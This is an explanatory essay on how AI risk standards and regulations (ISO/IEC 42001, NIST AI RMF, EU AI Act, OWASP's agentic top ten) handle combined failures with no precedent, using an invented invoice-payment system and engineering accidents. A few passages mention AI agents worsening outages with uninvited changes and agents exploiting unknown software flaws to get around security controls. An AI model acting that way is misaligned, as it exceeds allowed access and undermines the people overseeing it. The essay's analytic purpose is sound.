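# AI Risk Standards and Combined Failures That Have Not Yet Happened

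## AI risk standards, components and incidents

AI risk standards are published documents on how to find, judge and reduce the harm that AI systems might do. Expert committees write many of them, often under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Government agencies, research institutes and professional groups publish others, some of which are just lists of risks. The term "standards-based risk framework" covers any published standard, official guideline or consensus list on how to identify, assess and treat AI risks. Companies follow these frameworks to organise their safety work and to show that work to customers and regulators.

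Most frameworks treat risks one at a time, such as a language model making up a fact, a software agent holding more permissions than its job needs, or a reviewer clicking "approve" without reading. The accidents people fear often combine several of these, and many such combinations have no recorded cases.

Can a framework, or a company's compliance with one, show that an unprecedented combined failure is a real danger, or rule it out? A critic might conclude that a disaster is coming because every ingredient of it is on an official list, and a vendor might conclude that it isn't because the vendor has a certificate. Whether either conclusion follows depends largely on what the lists and certificates are. It helps to start with a concrete case.

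### An invented example: the invoice assistant

A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant to pay a million supplier invoices a year. One AI model reads the bank details off each invoice, a second model checks them, and a person then approves the payment. Money goes to the wrong account only if all three steps fail on the same invoice.

Each part, taken alone, errs on 1 invoice in 100. For the reading model, an error is a wrong account number. Most invoices reach the checking model and the person with the right number, so the error rate for each is the share of invoices on which they would miss a wrong number if there were one. An evaluator could measure this by planting wrong numbers and counting how many each of them misses. In a year, then, the reading model gets about 10,000 invoices wrong, the checking model would miss a wrong number on about 10,000, and the person would miss one on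 about 10,000. These three sets of invoices might overlap a lot, a little or not at all, and the separate error rates are not enough to determine which.

One more stipulation: nobody, at this company or anywhere else, has ever recorded an invoice on which all three failed together.

A component is any separable part of a deployed AI system: a model, a tool, a memory store, a checker, an outside service, or a human reviewer, such as the approver in this case. A combined failure is a harm that occurs only when two or more components err, or interact badly, in the same episode. A pathway is the ordered chain of events from the first fault to the harm. Here it runs from the misread number through the missed check and the careless approval to the lost money. An incident is an episode in which harm happened. A hypothetical pathway is one whose steps people have described but nobody has recorded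 from start to finish in one real incident.

The full chain of events in the invoice failure is hypothetical in this sense, but the first step already happens, since the reading model gets about 27 invoices wrong every day.

### Hazards, risks and controls

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. Calling a tired payment approver a hazard means only that they could cause harm. To state the risk, the company would have to know how often payments are misdirected and how much money is involved each time. The guide divides probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. A bank that can recall a payment the next morning makes it easier to limit the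 harm, even if the approver reads no more carefully.

ISO/IEC use "harm" to mean bodily injury and damage to property or the environment. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes harm to organisations, so a misdirected payment clearly counts. NIST otherwise define risk in nearly the same way, and add that being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that it is either high or low. Similarly, ISO/IEC state that the absence of an incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk. The invoice company has no figure for the risk of its three-part failure and no record of one occurring, but this does not justify the company in calling the failure rare or a critic in calling it likely.

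A control is anything that removes a hazard or reduces a risk. ISO/IEC calls this a "risk reduction measure" and gives examples ranging from protective devices to training and supervision. The risk that remains after controls are in place is the residual risk. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government on interacting AI agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) separate controls that prevent a failure from controls that catch it under way and limit the damage. At the invoice company, the checking model and the approver are both controls on the reading model. They are also components with their own error rates, so this combined failure consists largely of controls failing.

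Assurance means giving other people justified confidence in a claim about a system, through argument, testing or audit. Reid and colleagues use "assurance activity" more narrowly, to mean checking that controls work as intended. An example would be planting wrong account numbers to see whether the approver notices.

Conformity is the finding that an organisation or product meets the requirements of a standard. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils "specified requirements". If nobody specified a requirement about three errors on one invoice, the assessor had nothing to check on that subject. The word "safe" has a similar limit. According to ISO/IEC, it properly means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, but many people take it to mean protected from all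 hazards. For this reason, ISO/IEC prefer the term "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

### Standards, guidelines, lists and certificates

These documents differ in force, mainly according to whether they contain requirements. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* sorts management system standards on this basis. A Type A standard contains requirements, even if it also contains recommendations, while a Type B standard contains only recommendations or supporting information. This is roughly the everyday distinction between a "standard" and a "guideline". An organisation can meet or fail to meet a requirement, so only a document that contains requirements can support a certificate.

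NIST's framework is a guideline in this sense. Organisations adopt it voluntarily, and NIST set no level of tolerable risk in it, leaving that to the organisation, its sector and the law. Two invoice companies could therefore follow it with equal care while one accepted ten lost payments a year and the other accepted none. (NIST are now revising the 2023 text.)

A risk list is looser still: a catalogue of things that can go wrong, usually with suggested controls. Reid and colleagues offer one, which they describe as selective and weighted by current evidence, and they leave the choice of controls to whoever deploys the system. All three of the invoice company's weaknesses appear in their report:

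- Language models are prone to fabricating answers. The reading model could produce a plausible account number that is nowhere on the page.
- Agents that share a base model, training heritage or prompt also share blind spots. If the checking model comes from the same family as the reading model, it may misread the same smudged digit.
- Agents can act faster than human reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise. One approver who works 250 eight-hour days a year has about seven seconds for each of the million invoices.

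NIST also notes that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, a weakness relevant to the approver. A critic of the invoice company could therefore find official support for each fault separately, but by stipulation there is no record of the whole sequence occurring on a single invoice.

A certificate, unlike a standard, concerns whether one organisation or product met requirements that somebody else wrote. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies do that, and according to ISO, accreditation bodies formally recognise those certifiers. An organisation that claims to conform to a standard may not hold a certificate. It needs evidence for its claim, but an internal audit can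 supply that, whereas a certificate requires an independent outside auditor.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Some industries require certification, and the European Union has gone further with harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Official Journal of the EU carries a reference to such a standard, the law presumes that a system that complies with it meets the legal requirements it covers, and public authorities bear the burden of proving otherwise. Codes of practice do not bring this presumption. Neither do documents that contain only guidance, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

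This system of standards is very new for AI. The EU's AI Act applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the Official Journal reference for EN 18286, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes as the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI systems. A provider that complies with it gains a real legal advantage, because the presumption of conformity determines who has to prove what in a dispute with a regulator. However, the presumption does not measure how often a system goes wrong.

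### Management standards and product standards

A standard's subject is separate from its legal force. Management standards govern how an organisation works, while product standards govern what a system must do.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, the first international one for AI management systems. ISO describe it as a set of requirements for establishing, running and continually improving such a system in any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. If the invoice company holds a certificate for it, an auditor has looked at matters such as whether the company assesses its AI risks, monitors what happens and corrects its own practice. According to *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems*, a catalogue page from BSI, the British standards body, such a certificate generally means that the management system conforms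 to the requirements, that the organisation has put it into effect, and that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives. The company sets that policy and those objectives itself, so the certificate doesn't imply a limit on wrong payments unless the company chose to include one.

A product standard looks more like ISO/IEC's example of a brake requirement, in which a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h must stop within a given number of metres. A tester can drive the machine, brake and measure the stopping distance. The nearest equivalent for the invoice assistant would be a limit on the share of planted wrong account numbers that end in a payment. The committee's wording would matter a great deal, because a limit on wrong payments tests the three parts together. The invented company would pass a limit of 1 error in 100 for each part, which would not test them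 together.

The Joint Research Centre criticises existing international AI standards because they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the AI Act calls for attention to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The European Commission likewise found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. EN 18286 still concerns how a provider manages quality. A companion, prEN 18228, covers risk management for products and services that use AI, and is closer to a product standard. It was still a draft in February 2026, when the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters had finished a version in December and sent it to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry.

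The two kinds of standard are harder to tell apart for AI than for brakes. The Joint Research Centre expects even product-oriented AI standards to set requirements on processes and outcomes and let each provider work out the details for its own product, rather than prescribe specific measures for every AI system. In ISO/IEC's general description, either the committee assesses the risk from specific, known hazards and writes the result into the standard, or the manufacturer assesses the risk from the hazards it identifies. If a combined failure has no precedent, the committee may well have had no known hazard to assess. The company then has to make the assessment, and will do so only if somebody there thinks to ask what happens when both models and the approver miss the same wrong number.

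## When several faults make one failure

At the invoice company, money could reach the wrong account in at least four ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others. In an independent coincidence, several components err in the same episode for unrelated reasons. In a cascade, one component's error causes the next component to err. In a common-cause failure, a single condition makes several components err together. In an interaction failure, harm arises even though every component meets its own specification.

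### Four routes to one wrong payment

Suppose a coffee stain covers a digit on an invoice and the reading model guesses the digit wrong. At the same moment, a network fault cuts the checking model off from the supplier records, and the approver is on the phone. These lapses are unrelated. If all the company's errors were independent like this, all three lapses would occur together on about one invoice in a million, which is one a year.

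Now suppose the reading model gets the digit wrong and adds a note that the number matches the supplier's last invoice. The checking model treats the note as evidence and passes the number. The approver sees a green tick and approves it. This is a cascade, because the second and third errors would not have happened without the first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer invented example, in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and a logistics agent books the trucks. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions. People can also pass errors along. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a conceptual review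 of research on people working with AI, describes how fluent and confident output leads people to accept flawed conclusions too early. Both papers help explain how a cascade would work, but an invented example and a conceptual review can't establish how often one happens.

Faults with a common cause can occur together without one triggering another. Suppose a supplier uses a typeface in which 1 and 7 look almost the same. Both models come from the same family and read the 7 as a 1, and the approver, looking at the same scan, agrees with them. Neither model influenced the other, so running them in the opposite order would change nothing. Their agreement is also misleading. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented cases, five fraud-detection agents built on one base model all miss the same new scam, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree. Errors with a shared cause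 could coincide far more often than once a year.

The interaction failure is the strangest of the four because both models and the approver do their jobs as instructed. The reading model labels an account number "confirmed" when it has high confidence in every digit. The checking model has instructions to look up each number in the supplier records unless it is already "confirmed", but whoever wrote those instructions meant confirmed by the bank. The approver's job is to check the amount. A fraudster then sends a clearly printed invoice for a plausible amount, with their own account number on it. The reading model reads the number correctly and labels it "confirmed", the checking model skips the lookup, and the approver accepts the amount, so the payment goes to the fraudster. An evaluator who tested the checking model alone, on unlabelled numbers, would find nothing wrong with it.

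In Reid and colleagues' version, two agents understand the word "stable" differently. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is stable, meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout.

The boundaries between the four are not always sharp. If the purchasing agent's specification required it to compare forecasts with last year's sales, it erred when it ordered materials for 105,000 units, and the episode is a cascade. If the specification required it to buy whatever the forecast called for, it did its job, and from that point on the episode is closer to an interaction failure. The classification depends on what somebody wrote down beforehand, and the best-known argument about accidents of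 this kind has the same difficulty.

### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined five space missions that went wrong between 1996 and 1999 in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. She found that in most cases the hardware and software worked as specified and the accident came from their combined behaviour. Her lecture slides, *Software System Safety* (2004), distinguish these "system accidents" from accidents in which one or more components fail, usually assumed to be at random. An engineer who thinks only of component failures will try to make each part more reliable, which does not help if the parts already work as they should.

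One of the five was the Mars Polar Lander. NASA lost contact with it on 3 December 1999, as planned, just before it entered the Martian atmosphere, and never regained contact. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable sequence:

1. At about 1,500 metres the lander's three legs unfolded. The jolt made the touchdown sensors in the legs give a brief false signal, which in tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
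2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It stored that result.
3. At 40 metres the software began to act on the touchdown data. It first tested for sensors stuck in the "on" position and found none, because the jolt was long over. The stored result was still there.
4. The software shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

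The sensors were behaving normally, since engineers knew that they gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software followed its written requirements, which called for a landing signal after two consecutive positive readings from any good sensor. A separate document, with requirements for the whole system, prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but whoever carried the requirements over into the software's own specification left that rule out. Engineers fixed the problem for the next lander by adding one line of code to clear the stored result.

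JPL state that the software was "not properly implemented", which sounds very much like a component failure. The software did fail by the standard of the system document, though it met its own specification. This is a weakness in the slogan that accidents can happen without component failure, since anyone can turn an interaction failure into a component failure afterwards by writing a stricter specification. But a more modest version of Leveson's argument still holds, because a programmer who checked the code against its specification before the accident would have found nothing wrong.

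The software team tested a sensor stuck "on", and the code handled it correctly. Two weeks before the software review, the team working on the legs had a test result showing the brief false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. In June 1998 a test of the unfolding legs together with the flight software could have exposed the problem, but the sensors were miswired. The technicians corrected the wiring but did not unfold the legs again.

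Experts had also identified this failure pathway before the landing. After NASA lost a sister spacecraft in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces how smaller faults could combine to cause a failed landing. The tree included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, then described the software's design and testing to the experts. The description left them with no concerns, but they lacked a test of whether the software behaved as described. They dated their final report two days before the landing.

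This also means that an interaction failure can be predictable. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour as system behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the individual components. The lander's failure does not fit that definition, because anyone who had compared the leg test results with the code could have worked out what would happen.

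Backup components do not reliably prevent such failures either, as another of Leveson's cases shows. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a main guidance computer and a backup. On its first flight in 1996, both received the same unexpected value and shut down, as their designers intended a computer to do after a random hardware fault. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. This was both a common-cause failure and an interaction failure.

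### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further, arguing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that in some systems accidents like these are bound to happen. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his theory in terms of two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly alters the others. The invoice system is tightly coupled if money leaves as soon as the approver clicks, and more loosely coupled if payments wait overnight.

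Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design. Adding safety devices makes matters worse, because each device is one more part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

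The main reply came from researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. They found that two American aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, utility grid managers and firefighting teams did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They credited leaders who valued safety as much as performance, a culture of reliability at every rank, learning from near misses, and plenty of backup. They argued that if these organisations could run complex, tightly coupled systems safely for years, accidents in such systems were not inevitable.

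Dulac and colleagues reject both positions, though they are not neutral, since Leveson is one of them and the paper promotes their own systems approach. They argue that the high-reliability research studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and left enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. That fits Perrow's theory quite well. But the paper also points out, against Perrow, that designers can do more than add extra devices. They can simplify a system, loosen its coupling, or limit the damage without knowing the cause in advance, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship could sink.

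I think that reply to Perrow is the strongest argument of the exchange, and it carries over to the invoice company.

A clerk who phones the supplier before the first payment to any new account number would stop most wrong payments by all four routes, without anyone having to predict the route.

Perrow's theory also gives critics only limited support. It predicts that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually produce some surprising combination of faults, but not how often or which combination. It therefore can't establish that this particular failure of two models and an approver is due.

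### Has it happened before?

Whether a failure "has not yet occurred as a single incident" depends heavily on how it is described, not just on what the records show. Almost no incident is unprecedented if the description is broad enough, since companies have long made payments to the wrong people. But adding enough detail makes any incident unprecedented, because no past invoice failed with exactly the same smudge, supplier and distracted approver as the next one will.

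On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what followed, and the findings were published in January 2024 with a commissioned report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The driverless car braked, hit the woman and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The cameras had briefly picked up the woman's legs, but the software did not track them as a person, and the car drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath it.

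Was this new? All of these descriptions are true:

- A car hit a pedestrian and dragged her. Human drivers had done this many times.
- Control software registered the wrong kind of contact and carried out a manoeuvre that would have suited the right kind. The Mars Polar Lander had probably done this in 1999.
- A driverless car misclassified a collision with a person, and injured her further by pulling over. This appears to have been the first such case on public record.

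People's interests usually influence how specifically they describe a failure. A vendor has reason to prefer a detailed description, which supports "this has never happened" before an accident and "this was a freak event" afterwards. A critic has reason to prefer a general one, and can nearly always find a description general enough that the feared event has already happened.

A workable rule is to define the components, the links and the harm in writing before anyone searches the records. The components are the parts involved, named by function. The links are the ways one part's error or output leads to the next, or the shared condition that affects several parts. The harm is the kind of damage and its rough severity. Everything else, such as the city, the weather or the make of car, can differ. An earlier incident is a precedent if all three match. If only one or two match, the investigator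 reports which.

In the Cruise collision, the components are the software that classifies impacts, the software that tracks people, and the routine that chooses what to do after a crash. There are two links between them. A wrong classification selects the wrong manoeuvre, and losing track of the person removes the reason to stay put. The harm is further serious injury to a person the car has already hit. Earlier cases of human drivers dragging pedestrians match the harm but not the components or links. The lander loosely matches one link and nothing else. Under the rule, the collision was therefore new in October 2023. The same sequence in another company's car would be a repeat, even in another city on a wet night.

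Specifying the links is the step people are most likely to skip, and the four kinds of combined failure matter here. Suppose the invoice company found an old case in which both models and the approver missed the same wrong number for separate reasons: a stain, a network fault and a phone call. The components and the harm would match the case of the confusing typeface, but the links would not, so the old case would be little evidence of whether two models from one family share a blind spot. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the same discipline to far larger disasters by requiring a separate argument for each step between a first failure and the final outcome.

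### Where the rule gives awkward answers

The rule works less well when a new technology takes over an old job. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) forecasts an accident at a company that lets AI agents respond first when its software breaks down. The agents try to fix the problem and make the outage worse. Human engineers arrive late and have to separate the original fault from the agents' changes, while the agents may still be making more changes.

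Whether such a failure has happened before depends on how the component is described. If it is "an automatic system that takes corrective action", there are partial precedents. Hochstein cites the crashes of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX as cases in which the unexpected behaviour of complex control systems contributed to disaster. If the component is "an AI agent", those crashes don't count. Naming components by the job they do favours counting them. But Hochstein is worried because agents do the job in ways no human would have expected, as when OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls, and a conventional repair script can't improvise like that.

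Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves, and they advise retesting any agent after an update. But if components were named so narrowly that each version counted as a new one, a vendor who updated every month could truthfully claim every month that the current system had never caused an accident. A cautious convention would be to count an accident with an earlier version as a precedent until somebody shows that the update broke one of the links in the causal chain. The rule itself doesn't settle who should carry the burden of proof, so adopting this convention is a judgement.

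The Mars Polar Lander is hard to classify for another reason. The components, links and harm are all clear, and JPL had little doubt about the cause. But the lander sent no data during its descent, and the board classed seven of the 33 possible failures it considered as plausible and could not rule out the others. Engineers observed the false signal and the early engine shutdown only in ground tests. Strictly speaking, this pathway remains hypothetical, because nobody has recorded it from start to finish in a real incident. Yet it does not belong with accidents that people have only imagined. The record needs a separate category for failures that probably happened but were reconstructed afterwards. Better instruments would make such cases rarer, and the board's foremost recommendation for the next lander was to have it transmit data during descent.

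## What AI risk frameworks say about combinations

A framework can deal with combined failures in three ways. It can list single faults and leave readers to notice that they might coincide. It can name a combination, such as a cascade, as a risk in its own right. Or it can require someone to look for combinations in a particular system and record the result. Only the third approach would require the invoice company to ask what happens when both models and the approver miss the same wrong number.

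The main AI frameworks at the end of 2026 mostly address single faults. A few mention combinations of faults, but none of those in final form plainly requires a company to analyse them. A European code of practice and one paragraph of the EU's AI Act come fairly close. The exact wording matters because several passages use words like "interaction" to mean something other than failures that combine.

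### Risks recorded one component at a time

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups activities into four functions. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), "govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the context and the risks, "measure" covers assessing those risks, and "manage" covers what to do about them. Each function breaks down into numbered outcomes.

Under Map 4, an organisation should map risks and benefits "for all components of the AI system", including third-party software and data, and document their controls. Map 3.5 covers human oversight. The invoice company could meet both with three rows in a spreadsheet: one for the reading model's errors, one for the checking model's misses and one for the approver's carelessness. It would not need a row for all three happening together.

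An organisation that has not mapped the three-part failure does not have to measure it, because the measure function starts from the map. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation chooses ways of measuring the risks it listed while mapping, beginning with the most significant. The outcomes on safety, security, privacy and fairness all include the phrase "as identified in the map function". NIST offers a partial remedy in Measure 3.1, which calls for staff and methods to keep identifying "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks once a system is in use.

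If someone at the company does add the fourth row, Map 5.1 calls for the likelihood and size of the impact, based on expected use, past uses in similar settings, public incident reports, outside feedback or "other data". A hypothetical pathway has no incident reports, so the company would need other data, perhaps from planting wrong account numbers and checking whether they reach payment.

Without such a test, the company can still fill in the row honestly. Measure 1.1 also calls for organisations to properly document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and Measure 3.2 suggests ways to track risks that have no metric yet. The right entry is therefore "not measured" rather than "low" or "high", since NIST doesn't treat a failure to measure a risk as evidence of its size. There may be many rows like this one. NIST points out that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk,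 that a supplier may use different metrics from its customer or keep them private, and that laboratory results can differ from results in operation.

Manage 1.4 describes residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which could mislead a company that takes it literally. An earlier chapter of the same framework uses ISO's definition, the risk that remains after treatment. Suppose a misread number costs the invoice company €1 of a clerk's time when somebody catches it, and a lapse by the checking model or the approver costs nothing when the number is right. The three rows then add up to about €10,000 a year. That total would barely change whether one payment or a hundred were misdirected, because none of the rows includes the loss from a misdirected payment. NIST may well have meant "sum" loosely, but adding the rows gives the right total only if the combination has a row of its own.

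ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, also doesn't explicitly require organisations to assess combined failures. Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to have a process for identifying AI risks and assessing their consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, as well as their realistic likelihood where applicable. A combined failure can be one of those risks. But if an organisation lists three risks separately, each with a consequence and a likelihood, an assessor has no clause to cite against it for omitting the combination. An annex suggests sources of risk to consider, including the complexity of the environment and the level of automation. These might prompt an analyst to think about combinations, but the annex contains no requirements.

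ISO/IEC 23894 is slightly more helpful. This 2023 guidance document adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management guideline, to AI. ISO 31000 states that an event can have several causes, and its list of factors to consider includes "complexity and connectivity". An analyst who took that advice seriously would probably identify the three-part failure, but the advice is only a recommendation.

### What "interaction" means in the AI Act

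Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout a system's life. In the text adopted in 2024, paragraph 4 requires them to consider "the effects and possible interaction resulting from the combined application of the requirements" in that section of the Act.

This sentence is about interactions between legal requirements. The same section of the Act has rules on data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and a measure that serves one rule can interfere with another. For example, detailed logs help with record-keeping but give an intruder more to steal. Paragraph 4 calls for providers to weigh such effects and strike a balance, but not to work out what happens when a misread number reaches an inattentive approver.

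A provider who follows paragraph 4 carefully could find part of a combined failure, because accuracy and human oversight are both requirements and they affect each other. If the reading model becomes so accurate that the approver sees a wrong number only once a month, the approver may stop checking. But the provider would find this by asking how two legal duties fit together, and could easily miss a combination that involves only one duty, such as two models that misread the same typeface.

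NIST's framework states that "AI risks should not be considered in isolation" in a passage about company organisation. NIST wants firms to handle AI risks alongside cybersecurity, privacy and their other business risks, and notes that the developer of a system often doesn't know how customers will use it. Out of context, the quoted sentence is also easy to misread as an instruction to study combinations.

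A third passage, in the introduction to the map function, comes closer to the subject by describing how a combined failure can get into a design. NIST observes that the people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often can't see or control the other parts, so later decisions can undo good intentions at an earlier stage. The Mars Polar Lander's software review, held without the engineer responsible for the sensors, is a good example. But the passage is part of the explanation before the outcomes, and the outcomes themselves deal with components again.

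### Frameworks that name combinations

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) mentions combinations in general terms. Its summary says that AI risks can emerge from the "interplay" of technical features with social factors, including who operates a system and how it interacts with other AI systems. This covers nearly everything in the previous section, from the forecasting agent that misread a chart to the grid agents that disagreed about "stable", but it is too broad to show an analyst where to start.

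The most specific entry is "cascading failures", number eight in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of the main security risks for AI agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published the list in December 2025. Tenable (2025), a security company, reports that more than 100 industry experts contributed.

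*OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, a developer's blog post by Fainstein, quotes the formal definition of a cascading failure, in which a single fault "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm". The fault can be a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. It can spread through a feedback loop, in which two agents reinforce an error by using each other's outputs as inputs. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, Henderson and Nagpal's early draft of the ASI08 entry, also began with one compromised or malfunctioning agent setting off a chain reaction.

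The case of the forecasting agent fits this definition perfectly. Other combined failures fit it less well:

- If two models from one family each misread the same typeface, nothing has spread from one to the other. The common cause lies outside the definition unless the shared thing is itself a fault that travels, such as a poisoned memory that both models read.
- The grid agents had no hallucination, attack or corrupted tool between them. Each used the word "stable" correctly by its own lights, so there is no single fault to begin the chain.
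- Unrelated lapses on the same invoice do not form a chain at all.

Even a true cascade at the invoice company would fall under two entries. "Cascading failures" covers the step from the reading model to the checking model, since both are AI. The step from the checking model to the approver falls under entry nine, "human-agent trust exploitation", which Tenable describes as polished, confident explanations that mislead people into approving dangerous or erroneous actions. A company could discuss each entry at a separate meeting and never consider the whole cascade.

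OWASP's list does establish that many practitioners consider cascades worth preparing for. Whether that makes any particular cascade likely is a separate matter.

NIST has been working on a longer catalogue of attacks. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft by Hamin and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning involved, by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026), in the bulletin that announced it, describes a focus on attacks on agents, with a new index to help readers find them. (The draft refers to "SI systems". SI stands for super intelligence, the heading under which NIST's *Super intelligence* page, created in 2017 and updated in September 2026, now gathers the agency's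 AI work.)

The draft's stated aim is to give later standards a common vocabulary. That would help with combined failures, since two teams can't easily compare pathways if they use different names for the steps. But teams could adopt the vocabulary without analysing any failures. The draft is also about attacks, so it covers only failures that involve an attacker. It would cover the fraudster who sent the invoice company a clean, plausible invoice, but not the smudged digit and the tired approver, although the company loses the money either way. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the text may change.

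### Where the texts come close to a requirement

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. It is a voluntary way for developers of models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a very large scale.

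Measure 3.3 commits these developers to "systemic risk modelling", which the code's glossary defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a systemic risk from a model might arise. The developers must use methods at least as good as the state of the art and build on scenarios they have already written for each risk, whether or not the harm has ever occurred. No other framework covered here requires an account of hypothetical pathways as directly.

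The measure still doesn't require developers to analyze combined failures, such as two safeguards failing together. A developer could describe a pathway in which one person gets dangerous instructions from one model and carries them out, with no second component in error. However, a good pathway for a well-protected model would be hard to describe without considering combined failures. The code is also limited in scope because it singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Misdirected invoices are a much smaller harm. The code also deals with individual models, whereas the invoice failure depends on how one customer has arranged two models and a person.

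The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards on these models by October 2026, and instead presents the code of practice as a comparable tool. Because the code gives no presumption of conformity, a developer who follows it and models risk pathways diligently gets less legal protection than a harmonised standard would give.

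Article 9 also comes close to requiring providers to assess combined risks. Paragraph 5 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard be acceptable, and also "the overall residual risk" of the system. A provider that shows a regulator only that three component risks are each acceptable has met only half of this requirement, and the regulator can ask how it got from those three risks to a judgement about the whole system.

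The Act prescribes no method for making that judgement. A provider might add up the component figures, which would leave out the invoice assistant's wrong payments. Article 9 also limits the work in two ways. It starts from risks that are known or "reasonably foreseeable", and it covers only those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The first limit need not exclude failures that have not yet happened, since anyone who has seen a diagram of the invoice process can foresee all three steps going wrong. The second limit is more serious because, if a customer buys a reading model from one firm and a checking model from another, both providers may be unaware that the two models misread the same typeface.

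These duties do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. According to European Parliament Research, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so Article 9 would probably never bind the invoice company.

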